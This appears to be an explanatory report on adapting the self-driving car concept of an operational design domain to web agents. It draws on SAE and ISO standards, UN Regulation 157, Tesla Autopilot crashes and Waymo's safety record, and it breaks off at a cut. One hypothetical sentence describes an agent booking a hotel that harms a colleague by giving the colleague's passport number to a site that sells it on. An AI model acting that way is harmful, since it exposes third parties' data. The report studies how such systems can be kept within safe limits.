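# Defining an operational design domain for AI agents on the open internet

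## What is an operational design domain, and what is a software agent's equivalent?

An operational design domain (ODD) is a developer's statement of the conditions under which an automated system should work. The term comes from self-driving cars, where the statement can be short. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, gives the example of a motorway feature that drives only on four-lane divided motorways and only in the dry. A person in the driver's seat can check those conditions through the windscreen. A web agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it read and act on websites. If a user asks it to book a trip, it may encounter an airline's site, a hotel comparison page, a cookie banner, a login form and a payment screen that the bank redesigned that morning. To state which of those conditions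 the agent can handle, its developer would need terms for websites equivalent to "dry" and "divided" for roads, and it is far from obvious what those terms would be.

### The definition and the claim behind it

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International, the engineering society that created the numbered levels of driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines an ODD as the operating conditions that a driving system or one of its features is specifically designed for. These include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

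Two other standards define an operational design domain more briefly. ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". UL 4600, a standard for arguing that an autonomous product is safe, defines it as the "set of environments and situations the item is to operate within". The UL definition doesn't refer to roads or vehicles, so it would fit a web agent unchanged.

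The first version of SAE J3016, issued in 2014, used the vaguer term "driving mode" instead of ODD. The concept has since spread beyond driving. The European aviation regulator applies it to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from a 2025 German specification that applies it to AI on railways. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes ODDs for general-purpose AI.

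Behind all these wordings sits a conditional claim, and a little notation makes it easier to handle. Let W be the set of all situations a system may meet in use, and let W_ODD be the subset for which its makers designed it, so that W_ODD ⊆ W. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use this notation for agents built on language models. The claim then runs as follows:

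> For every situation w in W_ODD, the system behaves acceptably at a stated level of autonomy.

The maker promises nothing about situations outside W_ODD, but it doesn't predict failure there either. The motorway feature might handle drizzle well, but its maker hasn't promised that it will. A crash on a dry motorway at noon is therefore evidence against the maker's claim, while a crash in the rain is not, though whoever let the feature keep driving may be at fault.

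SAE treats each feature as having exactly one ODD, however many variables define it, and the feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion at the same time. A wet motorway at noon meets two of the three conditions in the opening example but is still outside the domain.

No developer can guarantee good behaviour in every situation w, so Bensalem and colleagues propose a guarantee that holds with some probability p over a population of situations. Each situation is still either inside or outside W_ODD. As a hypothetical example, if an agent behaves acceptably in 99% of the situations inside its domain, and 80% of the situations it meets are inside, its developer can vouch for acceptable behaviour in 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%, of the situations it meets. Narrowing the domain may raise the first figure, but it lowers the second unless something also keeps the agent from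 meeting the excluded situations.

A promise that a system is safe within its domain is of little use if the system can leave that domain without anyone noticing. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Hawkins asks car developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. Only the first is the conditional claim itself. The other two concern what happens when the system leaves its domain, and they may be harder to demonstrate for web agents.

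### What people confuse with an ODD

An ODD is most likely to be confused with the environment that a system actually meets. It is a description written in advance, so an ODD that specifies dry weather does not change when rain starts. It is also an approximation, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* stresses, and it can omit conditions that matter. Hawkins gives the example of cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at an oblique angle. If the ODD has no entry for lighting angle, every listed condition can hold while the car's cameras work poorly. The car is still within its written domain, but that domain includes situations that nobody designed for. Listing situations one by one would avoid this, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) rules that out even for driving, because nobody can enumerate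 every conceivable situation. Developers have to draw boundaries instead and hope that they chose the right variables.

The task is also a separate matter, and a car's is narrower than an agent's. SAE defines the driving task as the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. It excludes strategic functions, which are deciding whether to travel, when, and where to. Somebody else normally makes those decisions, although SAE allows that a robotaxi fleet may automate some of them, and the remaining task is much the same on every trip. A user who tells an agent "Book me a trip" delegates these strategic decisions to it. The agent has to choose dates, places and sellers, and its choices determine which websites it visits next. A car's destination also affects which roads it uses, but the car can refuse a destination outside its mapped area before it sets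 off, whereas an agent that is still deciding where to shop doesn't yet know which websites to check.

A system's level of automation is independent of its ODD. SAE calls the two "orthogonal" and uses the term "usage specification" for a particular level of automation within a particular ODD. Airport shuttles have run without drivers for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A feature that works on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, even if it sits at a lower level because it still needs a human on standby. Bensalem and colleagues make the same separation for agents. Membership of W_ODD determines whether the agent may act at all, and a separate "autonomy envelope" sets the autonomy level, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. *SecODD* (2026), which adapts the concept to software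 agents that defend computer networks, instead puts the permitted responses inside the ODD. Either convention can work if readers can tell which one a developer has adopted, because permission to read any page on a set of websites is very different from permission to pay on any of those pages.

An ODD is not evidence that a system is safe. The manufacturer writes it, and according to AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, the choice can depend on the technology, the use case or the business model. SAE also lists revenue potential as a possible reason for a limit. A narrow ODD might therefore reflect a weak system or a commercial decision. SAE describes J3016, its taxonomy of driving automation, as a set of definitions that implies no judgment about performance, and the 2026 edition includes a note that it is "not a safety standard". Evidence of safety has to come from elsewhere,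 and it will always be incomplete. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers of systems for the open world cannot foresee every situation, so they can reduce the remaining risk but never remove it. Developers can still show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the ODD makes this possible by defining the conditions their argument covers.

### Leaving the domain

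Domain exit occurs when conditions stop matching the ODD, whether or not the system detects it. SAE does not count every brief change in conditions as an exit, because the driving system determines when a change calls for a response. SAE gives the example of a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are worn away for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using its digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they later disappear for longer, it asks the human to take over. Allowing for brief changes is sensible when lane lines fade, but it relies heavily on the system's own judgment.

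The fallback is whoever or whatever takes over when the system cannot continue. Of SAE's six levels of driving automation, only levels 3, 4 and 5 matter here. Level 3 differs from level 4 in who the fallback is, and level 4 differs from level 5 in whether there is an ODD limit:

| Level | Is there an ODD limit? | Who is the fallback? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | A person, who need not supervise but must respond to a request to intervene |
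| 4 | Yes | The system itself; a passenger may be asleep |
| 5 | No | The system itself |

At level 3, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after its request, to give the person time to respond. At level 4, nobody has to respond. SAE defines a level 5 system as one that can drive wherever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could, so a white-out snowstorm would stop it too. Apart from conditions like that, W_ODD includes all of W, and the ISO specification for writing ODDs, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, describes the level 5 domain as unlimited.

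A developer who offers an agent for "any website" without stating conditions is either making a level 5 claim, with a skilled human web user in place of the skilled driver, or making no claim about safe operation at all. An agent that stops at a login page and asks its user to continue resembles level 3, and it depends on that user being present and paying attention. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so it needs a fallback like level 4's, and its developer needs some idea of what a good stopping point would be.

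For cars, that stopping point is the safe state, a condition in which stopping does little harm. SAE calls it a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. The car might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and summon help, or it might stop in its lane if there is nowhere better. SAE also notes that a driving system may operate outside its ODD for a while as it carries out the fallback. This is hard to avoid, because rain can take the car outside its ODD before it has time to park. Engineers must therefore design and test the fallback to work in part of W outside W_ODD, where the system's ordinary promise no longer applies. An agent that has paid for a flight but not yet found a hotel is in a similar position, with no obvious safe state to stop in.

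### How a web agent works

A language model on its own produces text. To turn that text into actions, such as making a booking, developers surround the model with software called a harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines it as the infrastructure that mediates between the model's output and external action, tracks state across model calls, constrains which actions are possible, and handles memory, observation and recovery outside the model. The harness exposes specific capabilities, called tools, such as fetching a page, filling in a form or running code. Some agents work through an ordinary graphical interface, taking screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard commands.

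*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) formally describes the whole arrangement as a loop. At step t the world is in state S_t, which for a flight booking includes the airline's seat inventory as well as the page on the screen. The agent receives an observation O_t that covers only part of that state. The system updates its memory M_t from the previous memory, the new observation, the model's last reasoning and the result of its last action. The model then generates a reasoning trace Z_t, and from it an action A_t that uses one of the tools. The website responds, the state becomes S_{t+1}, and the outcome feeds into the next round. For example, the agent reads a list of fares, chooses one, clicks it, finds that the fare has gone up, and has to reconsider.

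After the model proposes an action, such as a click, the harness can apply a rule before carrying it out. Liu describes permission policies that allow the action, deny it or hold it for a person's approval. A developer who wants to enforce a limit regardless of what the model generates has to do so in the harness or outside it, in the network or the account that the agent uses.

Under this design, the agent can never compare w itself with W_ODD. It has only an estimate built from observations, which Bensalem and colleagues write as ŵ. A genuine checkout page and a perfect copy on a fraudster's server could produce the same screenshot, although only the genuine page belongs in any sensible ODD. A check that looks only at the screenshot cannot tell them apart, however capable the model is.

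An ODD also belongs to the model, harness and tools together. Liu cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that holds the task and workspace constant while changing the harness, as evidence that changing the harness alone can change the result. Phrases like "the model's domain" are therefore incomplete. A developer who adds a payment tool or changes how the harness summarises old pages may have changed W_ODD without touching the model.

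### The live web and smaller worlds

The live web is the public internet as it is at the moment of use. Other people own its contents and change them without consulting the agent's developer. If an agent has unrestricted access, W includes anything those people may publish, and the developer can narrow the gap between W and W_ODD only by building a system that handles more of what they publish.

The alternative is to shrink W. In a bounded deployment, software limits the sites, data or actions available to the agent, often with an allowlist, which permits only the listed items. A travel agent might be able to search three approved booking sites and hold a reservation, but have no access to a payment card. These limits rule out many situations, but the sites' owners can still redesign a page or publish a misleading review.

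A closed world is the extreme case, in which the deployer has supplied or listed everything the agent can encounter. WebArena, a test environment with 812 tasks on reproducible shopping, forum, software-development and content-management sites, is a closed world for research. The closest equivalent in transport is the driverless airport shuttle. In both, someone makes W fit inside W_ODD before the system starts, so the system can leave its domain only if the enclosure fails, for example through a gap in the barrier or an unintended connection to the internet.

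## How do car makers define and enforce an operational design domain, and has it worked?

Unlike the airport shuttle, a car on a public road has no barrier around it, so its maker has to write the domain down and give the car a way to check that it is inside. The results have been mixed. Tesla published limits for its Autopilot system but let drivers switch it on outside them, and at least two drivers who did so died. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, keeps its cars to areas and roads it has chosen, and they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. However, they have also driven past stopped school buses on streets inside the domain.

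### A shared vocabulary for roads

Engineers usually start from a taxonomy that divides road conditions into general categories, then into specific features. The British Standards Institution published one, PAS 1883, in August 2020, with three top-level categories: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. ISO 34503, the international specification for writing ODDs, followed in 2023 and uses the same three. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the stationary, transient and moving parts of a road scene.

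Scenery includes the type of road, its lanes and surface, junctions, structures such as tunnels and toll plazas, temporary features such as roadworks, and zones such as the area around a school. Environmental conditions are weather, light, and particles in the air such as fog or smoke. They also include connectivity, because a car that relies on satellite positioning or a data link can lose either one. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the car's own speed.

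To write an ODD, an engineer goes through the tree and marks each item as permitted or excluded, or gives it a range. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) argues that ISO 34503 misnames its tree, because the tree describes the operational domain, roughly the conditions on the road. The tree supplies only a vocabulary, and each maker still has to choose its own limits.

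An item such as "rain" also needs a number before anyone can check it. The European Union approves fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. In a draft of the annexes, the European Commission (2021) listed the kinds of figures it had in mind, including the shortest range of vision in fog, the heaviest rainfall by an official definition, the deepest water the vehicle may drive through, the strongest wind, and the brightest and dimmest light. The draft also mentioned minimum and maximum temperatures for full-speed operation, which suggests that a car need not stop at every limit and might, for example, drive more slowly on a very cold day.

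### One domain filled in: automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 is an example of a completed entry. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed while the driver does something else. These systems count as level 3 because the driver must take over on request. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. It sets outer boundaries, and each manufacturer declares its own ODD within them.

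| Branch | Condition | As first adopted | As amended, from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical separation between opposing directions | Unchanged |
| Scenery | Lanes | The car's own lane | Lane changes permitted |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, light, visibility | No fixed figures; the maker declares the sensors' range and a strategy for conditions that shorten it | Unchanged |
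| Dynamic elements | The car's own speed | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 130 km/h |

The road-type condition lets a developer exclude many kinds of situations without naming each one. A road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and separates oncoming traffic also has no driveways and no junctions where a truck could cross in front of the car. The weather condition is much weaker because it lets the manufacturer set the numbers.

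Governments disagreed on how quickly to widen this domain. Germany proposed the higher speed in September 2020, before the first version had come into force. The Swiss expert called the increase counterproductive, and experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it either. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum nevertheless adopted it in June 2022, along with provisions on lane changes, stopping and emergency vehicles.

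When the car approaches the edge of its domain, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. Any film or game on the car's own display must switch off at once. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, turning on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

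Under these rules, a higher speed limit also affects the other entries in the table. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop at that rate of braking, a total of about 200 metres. At 130 km/h, it needs 361 plus 163 metres, or about 524. Every other condition in the ODD has to hold over that longer distance, or at least do no harm if it fails, so the car must recognise the end of its domain much further ahead.

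### How the car checks its own domain

Much of the checking happens before the car starts driving. A map records which roads have a divider, how many lanes they have and where the approved area ends. The car finds its position on the map, and a geofence, a boundary drawn in software, keeps the route planner from choosing a road outside the area. Ünal and colleagues recommend removing unsuitable roads from the network so that the car does not have to recognise them as it drives.

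A map doesn't show current weather, so the car measures rain and light, estimates how far away its cameras, radar or laser scanners can currently detect objects, and compares that range with what it needs at its present speed. It also has to monitor the sensors themselves, since mud on a lens can shorten the range as much as fog does. The hardest conditions to check are features that have changed since the last survey, such as worn lane markings or a new construction site. The car has to recognise these from its sensor data.

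Ünal and colleagues, several of whom work at Volkswagen, tested whether general-purpose models that accept images could recognise driving conditions in photographs without special training. They chose 232 conditions, mostly from ISO 34503, and collected ten photographs of each. The set covered road signs, lane markings, scenery, weather, and problems that make perception harder, such as illegible signs. It left out pedestrians and vehicles, which existing detectors handle well. The researchers measured recall, the share of photographs for which a model named the labelled condition.

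The prompt made a large difference. When GPT-4o received all 232 labels in a single list, its recall was 0.40. Recall rose to 0.73 when the researchers split the labels among five prompts, each written for an expert in one category, and told the model to reason through visible evidence before answering. That version used about 24,000 tokens per photograph, which is a lot to process for a system that has to keep up with traffic. Asking the model to recheck its answers reduced recall to 0.36, and asking it to identify the type of street first reduced it to 0.22, because mistakes about the street carried into its later answers.

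Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for the best result at 0.73, while the open models Llama 4 Maverick and Molmo scored 0.67 and 0.45. Ünal and colleagues judged 0.73 too low for a monitor on board a car, because the system could switch on in unsafe conditions if the monitor missed a violation. They considered it high enough for tasks such as auditing a route in advance, where a person can catch the errors.

A cautious monitor can also raise false alarms. On Mapillary Vistas, a street-image collection with fewer and more familiar categories, Gemini found 98% of the labelled objects, but only 71% of its detections were correct. In a moving car, each false detection could cause a needless stop, which is dangerous in dense traffic. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. But most of the photographs showed clear daytime scenes that the researchers had picked to be unambiguous,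 and these are easier to interpret than images from a car's camera on a wet night.

### What road domains tend to leave out

A system can recognise a condition only if someone put it on the list. To give the industry a public master list, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) collected factors that had mattered in their own safety work in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* The factors go well beyond weather and road type. Koopman summed up the argument by saying that a geofence alone does not make validating a self-driving car tractable.

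Koopman and Fratrik say an ODD should describe local social norms as well as traffic law. Their list of events includes a civilian directing traffic, a police officer pulling the car over, a distressed passenger, and residents who put chairs in the street to save a parking space. It also includes attacks on the vehicle and people who can't follow the rules, such as small children. Their list of objects includes funeral processions, street festivals, farm animals, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft.

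Other omissions are how fresh the data about roads and infrastructure are, and how often the car should expect to meet rare things that are still in scope, such as toll booths and police stops. Hawkins reports that the authors want an ODD to state both. A car that meets one toll booth a month and a car that meets forty a day could have the same ODD on paper, but the second needs far more evidence that it can pay the toll. The frequency also determines how many people the operator must have ready in case the car needs help.

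Koopman and Fratrik don't expect any such list to be complete, but theirs can keep a developer from forgetting a problem that someone else has already met, such as a funeral procession.

### Tesla: limits in the manual

Even a complete list of conditions would achieve little if the car didn't enforce it. In May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck crossed in front of him at an intersection. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died. Autopilot is a level 2 system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road the whole time.

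In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers build in safeguards to limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla said it would evaluate the recommendations and keep telling customers to stay attentive, Fortune (2017) reported. Five other manufacturers told the board what steps they were taking, but Tesla had still not formally replied when the board returned to the subject in 2020.

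By then the NTSB had investigated four Autopilot crashes. Its *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) lists the limits Tesla had published. Autopilot was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, and not for city streets, sharp bends or weather with poor visibility. These limits form an adequate ODD, and they exclude the Williston road. But the software did not check the class of road, so a driver could turn Autopilot on almost anywhere it could detect lane markings.

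According to the NTSB, level 2 cars could already determine what type of road they were on and whether it suited the system, so the missing check was technically feasible. Tesla objected on principle, telling the board that ODD limits did not apply to level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", and that Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

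Tesla's position is partly reasonable, because a level 2 car always has a driver as its fallback, and an attentive driver would have seen the truck. But people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always gets things right, and Autopilot measured their attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel, which has very little to do with where they are looking. The NTSB concluded that misuse was foreseeable. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot struck another crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, at 68 mph, and its driver also died. More than 34 roads and private driveways joined that highway within the surrounding five miles.

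A road-type check would have kept Autopilot off in Williston and Delray Beach. It would probably not have helped in the Mountain View, California, crash that prompted the 2020 report, because that car was on a multi-lane highway. Autopilot steered it out of its lane and into a barrier at about 71 mph. The lane markings there had faded, so the road arguably fell outside the published limits, but only a camera could have detected this. The driver was probably playing a game on his phone. In the last minute before the crash, the car detected no force on the wheel 43% of the time and gave no warning.

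No agency made Tesla add the check. The NTSB can only make recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, told the board that it did not plan to verify that makers enforce their ODDs and preferred to act if a pattern of defects appeared. In October 2021 the board's chair wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had still not responded, according to TTNews' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

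In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to update the software for Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention when Autosteer was used away from controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. It did not confine Autosteer to the roads Tesla had designed it for. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars with the update had continued to crash.

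Eight years after Williston, Tesla had strengthened its checks on the driver, who serves as the fallback, but still did not enforce the ODD's boundary. The published ODD let Tesla maintain its claim about where Autopilot worked, since a crash at a junction fell outside it, but it did not stop drivers from using Autopilot at junctions.

### Waymo: a domain that grows

Waymo's cars are level 4, with no driver to choose the operating environment, so the company has to enforce the limits itself. A passenger can't order a ride to a street outside the service area. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation.

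Waymo opens each new city in stages. It first drives with a specialist in the car, then without one for employees only, then for invited riders, and finally for anyone with the app. Waymo opened Houston and Dallas to everyone in August 2026, after about six months with riders from a waiting list. It was still preparing to test without a specialist on Dallas freeways, which it described as the last step before offering those routes to the public. In July it was preparing employee-only driving in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. City and road type are separate entries in a road taxonomy, and Waymo extends them one at a time.

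Mileage has grown very quickly as a result. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, and by the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. The company publishes crash rates for these miles next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
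| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo made these comparisons itself, and the results depend on how it built the human benchmark. It weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It doesn't correct its other two benchmarks for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

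Independent researchers at IIHS found similar results. They took the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure for the reduction.

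The results varied by city. The IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's current data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash. But a claim that holds across five cities may be weaker in the newest one. The IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies other than Waymo don't disclose their mileage.

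All these numbers describe performance inside the domain. The benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo explains that neither its own data nor the human data include significant snowfall, because the cities it compares don't get any. Denver has snowy winters, and 271 million miles driven elsewhere provide little evidence of how the cars would handle one. Those miles are still strong evidence for Waymo's claim, which is limited to the domain, and that limit is a large part of why the claim can be tested.

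### Events inside Waymo's domain

Crash rates also leave out failures that don't involve a crash. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service.

Waymo's engineers had anticipated dark traffic lights. The company says its cars treat them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But when a car's software had low confidence that it was safe to proceed, it could send a request for confirmation to a remote worker. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

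An ODD that permits dark traffic signals can therefore fail when hundreds of them go dark at once. The domain had an unwritten condition that enough remote workers would be free to answer. Koopman and Fratrik's advice to state how often the car will meet rare elements comes close to covering this, but an average would not have been enough, because operators also need to know how many cars will need help in the same hour. Whether waiting at an intersection is a safe state also depends on how many cars do it, since one is a nuisance but dozens can block ambulances during a blackout.

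The school-bus failures are harder to explain as unforeseen. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, a rule every learner driver knows. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around such a bus. Austin's school district recorded similar violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, which would have narrowed the domain by place and hour until the company had a fix. Waymo instead changed the software and filed a recall on 10 December 2025. According to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026), the defect could cause a car to slow down or stop for the bus and then pass it.

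Waymo told NHTSA that every affected car had the new software by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has not yet reached a finding and that the total number of incidents isn't public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Its recall filing reported no collisions, so this behaviour would not have affected the injury rates in the table above.

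The cars made the error on approved streets in approved conditions, so no geofence or weather sensor could have caught it. Under the conditional claim, this is direct evidence against the maker, which the Williston crash was not. It also weakens the usual argument for learning from experience. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses even after the company knew about the problem, wrote software for it and installed that software on the whole fleet.

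## What would an operational design domain for a web agent have to state?

Waymo's school-bus failures count against its claim because the company had said which streets and conditions the claim covered. The developer of a web agent can't yet be so specific, because there is no agreed vocabulary for describing websites like the one ISO 34503 provides for roads. Since 2023, several authors have proposed what an ODD should contain for general AI models, for robots that run on language models, and for agents inside banks. Their proposals describe in great detail what an agent may do, but give much less detail about what a website must be like for the agent to work properly on it, which is harder to specify.

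### Why general models need a stated domain

Heidy Khlaaf wrote *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023. She argues that most audits test a model's general properties without specifying where people will use it. A general model has so many possible uses, each with its own risks, that evaluating its safety becomes "intractable". Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

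She also wants the assessment to cover harm that a system causes while doing what its makers intended, so she separates safety from alignment. For example, an agent might find the cheapest hotel, as its user asked, but harm a colleague by giving the colleague's passport number to a site that sells it on.

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories. *Application* is the field of use, with 17 sample areas such as health, law and finance. *Users and agents* covers everyone involved, including the people whose data the system uses and any human in the loop, whose role can range from correcting errors to being accountable for them. *Vector* is the part of the system through which harm occurs, such as training data, source code or an interface. *Protected characteristics* include race, disability and migration status, and *assets* include money, data and computing power.

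An assessor turns these categories into columns of a hazard table and works through their combinations. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training data contained too few images of them. The entry for this hazard has "human health" under application, "end user" under users, "training data" under vector and "race" under protected characteristics. The assessor then rates the hazard by severity and probability, although Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the probability for a machine-learning model.

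This helps developers find hazards they might otherwise overlook. A running agent can't use the categories to check whether it is inside its domain, because hardly any of them have values that change from one page to the next. A car can compare today's rain with a limit in its ODD, but "finance" and "end user" stay the same when a bank redesigns its payment screen, even if the agent can no longer use the new screen. Khlaaf calls the categories a baseline and encourages developers to add their own, which could include categories that cover such changes.

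### World states and a bound on safety

The ODD that Bensalem and colleagues propose is closer to the automotive original. They describe W_ODD, the set of situations the system is designed for, along five dimensions. Three follow the road standards: the physical configuration, such as geometry and obstacles; the perceptual configuration, such as working sensors and visibility; and the context, such as time of day and how crowded a place is. The two new dimensions are governance, which covers who has authorised what and where policy forbids the agent to go, and social context, which covers privacy and restricted roles. For example, if a hospital doesn't allow a robot to cross a crowded corridor at a certain hour, the corridor is outside the domain at that hour, even if the robot is physically able to cross it.

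Some of these dimensions have clear equivalents on the web. Visibility might correspond to whether the page has finished loading, and context might include whether the user is logged in. Governance could include a site's terms of use. Physical geometry has no obvious counterpart, though a page's layout may come closest.

The autonomy envelope limits the agent's autonomy, tools and running time based on the system's current estimate of the world, so it can shrink as conditions worsen. For example, an agent that can't confirm a fare might keep its search tool but lose its payment tool. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *Setting AI in context* (2022), a study of automated driving, wanted something similar. They said an ODD needs a companion description of conditions in which performance is degraded but still safe.

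Bensalem and colleagues place the ODD in the middle layer of a three-layer design, in which the layers differ in what information they need and when it arrives. The user layer checks a plan against the user's intentions, policies and ethical rules before the system observes the world. The operational layer estimates the state of the world and determines whether it is in the ODD. The functional layer monitors the action as it happens.

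The running example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if residents need it, and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting. The user layer rejects any plan that would take the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for the dim corridor to Room 12. The functional layer makes the robot wait when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm as it hands over a glass.

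Each layer has some probability of keeping its guarantee: p_U for the user layer, p_O for the operational layer and p_F for the functional layer. The chance that all three hold is at least

> P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

Each of the three layers fails with probability 1 − p. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so the chance of at least one failure is the sum of the three probabilities. If each layer works 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time. Independent failures would give 0.99³, or 97.03%, so allowing for every kind of dependence barely lowers the figure here. Allowing for dependence matters because the same language model may power several layers, and one misleading input could defeat them all.

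The bound gets much weaker as the layers get weaker. For the care robot, Bensalem and colleagues assume values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a guarantee of only 0.77. If the operational layer falls to 0.75, the guarantee drops to 0.62, and raising both of the other layers to 0.99 increases it only to 0.73. Better policies or more careful clicking therefore can't make up for a developer's inability to say whether the agent is in its domain.

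The simple bound above is correct, but the paper also gives a tighter one that is not a valid lower bound. It adds the chance of each pair of layers failing together but omits the correction for cases in which all three fail at once. In the paper's table it comes to 0.830, higher than the exact value of 0.826 calculated from the same inputs.

Estimating the probabilities is harder. The care-robot figures are illustrations based loosely on published results for other systems. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods for independent samples don't apply. The developer also has to estimate everything again after changing the model. On the live web, estimates can go out of date because the pages tested last month may no longer exist.

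The functional layer also needs a different purpose in a web agent, because most of the tools that Bensalem and colleagues propose for it prevent collisions and limit a robot's force. The closest equivalent may be a check when the agent clicks. For example, a fare can change between the plan and the purchase, so the harness could compare the total on the final page with the total the user approved, and stop if they differ. That would preserve the idea that some facts become available only during the action, but someone would still have to work out which facts matter on a website.

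### Four axes for an agent in a bank

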